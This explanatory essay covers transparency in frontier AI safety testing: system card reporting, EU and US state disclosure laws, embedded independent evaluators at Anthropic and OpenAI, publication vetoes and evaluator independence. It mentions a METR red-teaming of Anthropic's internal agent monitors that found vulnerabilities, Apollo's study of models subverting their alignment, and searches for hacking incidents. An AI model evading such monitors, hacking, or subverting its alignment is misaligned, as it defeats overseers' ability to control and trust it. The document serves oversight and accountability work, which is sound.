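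Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including the severity of that harm. This covers harmful requests, such as for self-harm instructions, and innocent questions where a wrong answer could hurt the person asking, such as the right dose of a drug. The definition excludes tests of specific capabilities, so the advice is aimed at propensity and safeguard tests, not at the rule-out tests used in many decisions about weapons and cyberattacks.

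Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, separate guidance for a $5 million grant programme, is more concrete about design. Researchers should state precisely what they are measuring (the estimand) and what counts as a pass or a fail (the scoring rule), explain why it matters, and note gaps in the evidence. They should also count harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. These requirements are sensible for any safety test.

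Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, two months before the recommendations. Its executive summary does several things well. It reports needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and it discloses bad results, such as Opus 5.5 refusing malicious requests less often than any other model in the tests of coding and computer use. It also states that those tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production.

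But the summary gives nearly all its comparisons in words. On single messages, the share of harmless responses was "slightly lower" than for Opus 5. That could mean a fall from 99.5% to 99.0%, which would double the rate of harmful responses. Anthropic also writes that external testing was consistent with its judgement about AI research, but the summary doesn't name the testers or describe what they did.

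Some decision rules in the summary are clearer than others. The rule for AI research has a numerical threshold, the twofold acceleration. For help with novel biological weapons, Anthropic's stated reason is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had disqualified an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Readers can't tell from this how much improvement would have been enough.

A few more numbers would take little space in the summary, which is the part most people will read in a document this long. But the detailed chapters are the natural place for counts and intervals, so it would be unfair to judge the whole card by its summary.

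### What the law requires

The EU and California both require developers to disclose something about their risk assessments, but they leave much of the measurement to the developers.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Other companies must show compliance by some other means. The Code asks signatories for rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It also requires them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). There are exceptions, such as when a company searches properly and can't find anyone qualified.

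Much of the disclosure under the Code goes to the regulator instead of the public. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and describe their security measures. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers models that a company uses only internally.

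California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report to the state on risks from internal use, "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text.

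Delaney and colleagues point out that neither of these state laws sets a minimum standard for the plan. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the reasoning behind SB 53 is that companies hold much of the technical expertise and lawmakers need more evidence before they can write good rules. So the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to check companies' claims.

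The law's approach seems a reasonable way to begin, but it makes precise commitments riskier for developers, and most safety frameworks were already vague. For example, a promise to run 3,000 independent trials with a named grader is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing."

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. An auditor can confirm that a company did what its framework describes, but if the framework describes a weak test, the company can run that test and pass the audit.

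The rules for reporting incidents are much more exact than those for reporting tests. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No comparable rule specifies how many attempts a test should include or requires a developer to report its grader's errors.

Delaney and colleagues propose a common template for reports on internal use that would satisfy all three sets of rules. The template groups the evidence into a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, and developers would write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Details of protections against dishonest employees would go in a confidential annex for regulators, because publishing them could help such employees get around the protections.

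### Evaluators inside the company

Even with better reporting, readers of a system card wouldn't know which tests the company ran and left out, and some evidence would still be too sensitive to publish. To address this, companies and evaluators have settled this year on bringing independent evaluators into the company, with access similar to an employee's.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model through an external connection, often for only a few days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses a model, or how its staff respond to a warning.

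In the first trial of embedded evaluation, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues regard this as evidence that such work is feasible and valuable. One success can't show how often embedded evaluators would find something, but a test through an external connection could not have found these vulnerabilities.

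The arrangements have since grown. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to embedded evaluation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a METR team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits on access.

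Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to get a reason whenever the company refuses a request. They also want evaluation to be continuous. They acknowledge drawbacks, including the staff time required, legal and reputational risks, and the possible exposure of trade secrets. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already accept on-site inspection, so these drawbacks are evidently manageable, although inspectors there don't usually have to judge a technology that changes every few months.

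### Who decides what they publish?

An embedded evaluator's findings help outsiders only if they are published intact. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review of its misalignment argument or to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor edits after hearing the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

If a company can veto the publication of a review, outsiders may never learn that it has done so. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and a company blocks half of those. Only a third of the published reviews will then be critical, and readers will have no way of knowing that the rest are missing. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, even with the October review, which was severe enough to tempt a company inclined to use its veto.

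The November review of automated research had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers could then at least give less weight to conclusions that rested on hidden evidence. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had likewise tried to mark each place where they relied on private evidence, such as five passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

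More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders have signed an open letter calling for further limits on companies' control. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

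Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI kept the team away from some part of training, Apollo could say so, even if it couldn't describe what happened there.

Money can also influence evaluators. Apollo Research generally charges its clients a market rate, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. This meets the open letter's condition on payment, but an evaluator that wants another contract next year still has a reason to be lenient. The letter therefore also asks for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. Donations can provide this, and METR announced in August that it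 had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges compares this with accounting rules, under which auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

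METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because these ties did not stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic on important points in its two autumn reviews. But it has agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk every time. An accurate evaluator would do that if the risks were low, and a friendly one would do it even if they were higher. A second team without those ties could help determine which explanation is right by reviewing the same evidence separately. The open letter asks companies to use several evaluators and to let them publish their disagreements.

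Such a team may be hard to find, because people move between companies and the organisations that scrutinise them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Gyges is right that METR's team is small for the task. Anthropic's own search for hacking incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If six people each read 100 transcripts a day for 250 working days, they would read 150,000 in total, or about 0.03%. The team therefore has to rely on samples and on AI tools, which make grading errors. METR's new funding may let it hire more people.

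The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. The supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei has compared them, get their powers from the law. METR can publish or leave, but it can't stop a release or demand a document. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that the scheme may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. This lack of authority doesn't make an embedded evaluator's measurements wrong, but it does mean the company can end them whenever it wants.

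Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that the science of loss-of-control risk has no agreed standard of the kind auditors normally check claims against. Companies don't make structured claims that somebody could cleanly verify, which also complicates Apollo's proposal to organise embedded evaluations around developers' safety claims. Cotra argues that evidence about risk should be public, since the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

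Anthropic says it can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Those reasons are fair, but they apply to very little of what readers need to judge a test. Publishing the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt, the grader's error rates and the decision rule would seldom help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. Embedded evaluators are needed to check the sensitive evidence, but companies could publish most of the rest now.

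### 154 findings without a public answer

Outsiders also need to know what a company did about a problem once somebody found it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Casper, Singh and colleagues, examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

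The researchers judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks and found no specific and proportionate company response to 154 of them (86%). They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86% may therefore include problems that companies fixed without reporting it. If companies had fixed half of the 154 problems this way, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%, but the study's figures would be the same. Some findings may also have concerned models that the developer was about to replace, so a separate fix did not seem worthwhile.

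The study is good evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether companies act on outside findings, but weak evidence of how often they do. If a red team finds a weakness and the next model does better on the same test, readers need to know whether the developer fixed the general problem or only trained the model on that test to interpret the improvement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a reply to each embedded assessment, saying which recommendations they will adopt and how, and then report their progress. If companies did the same for other outside findings, researchers could later count fixes instead of announcements.
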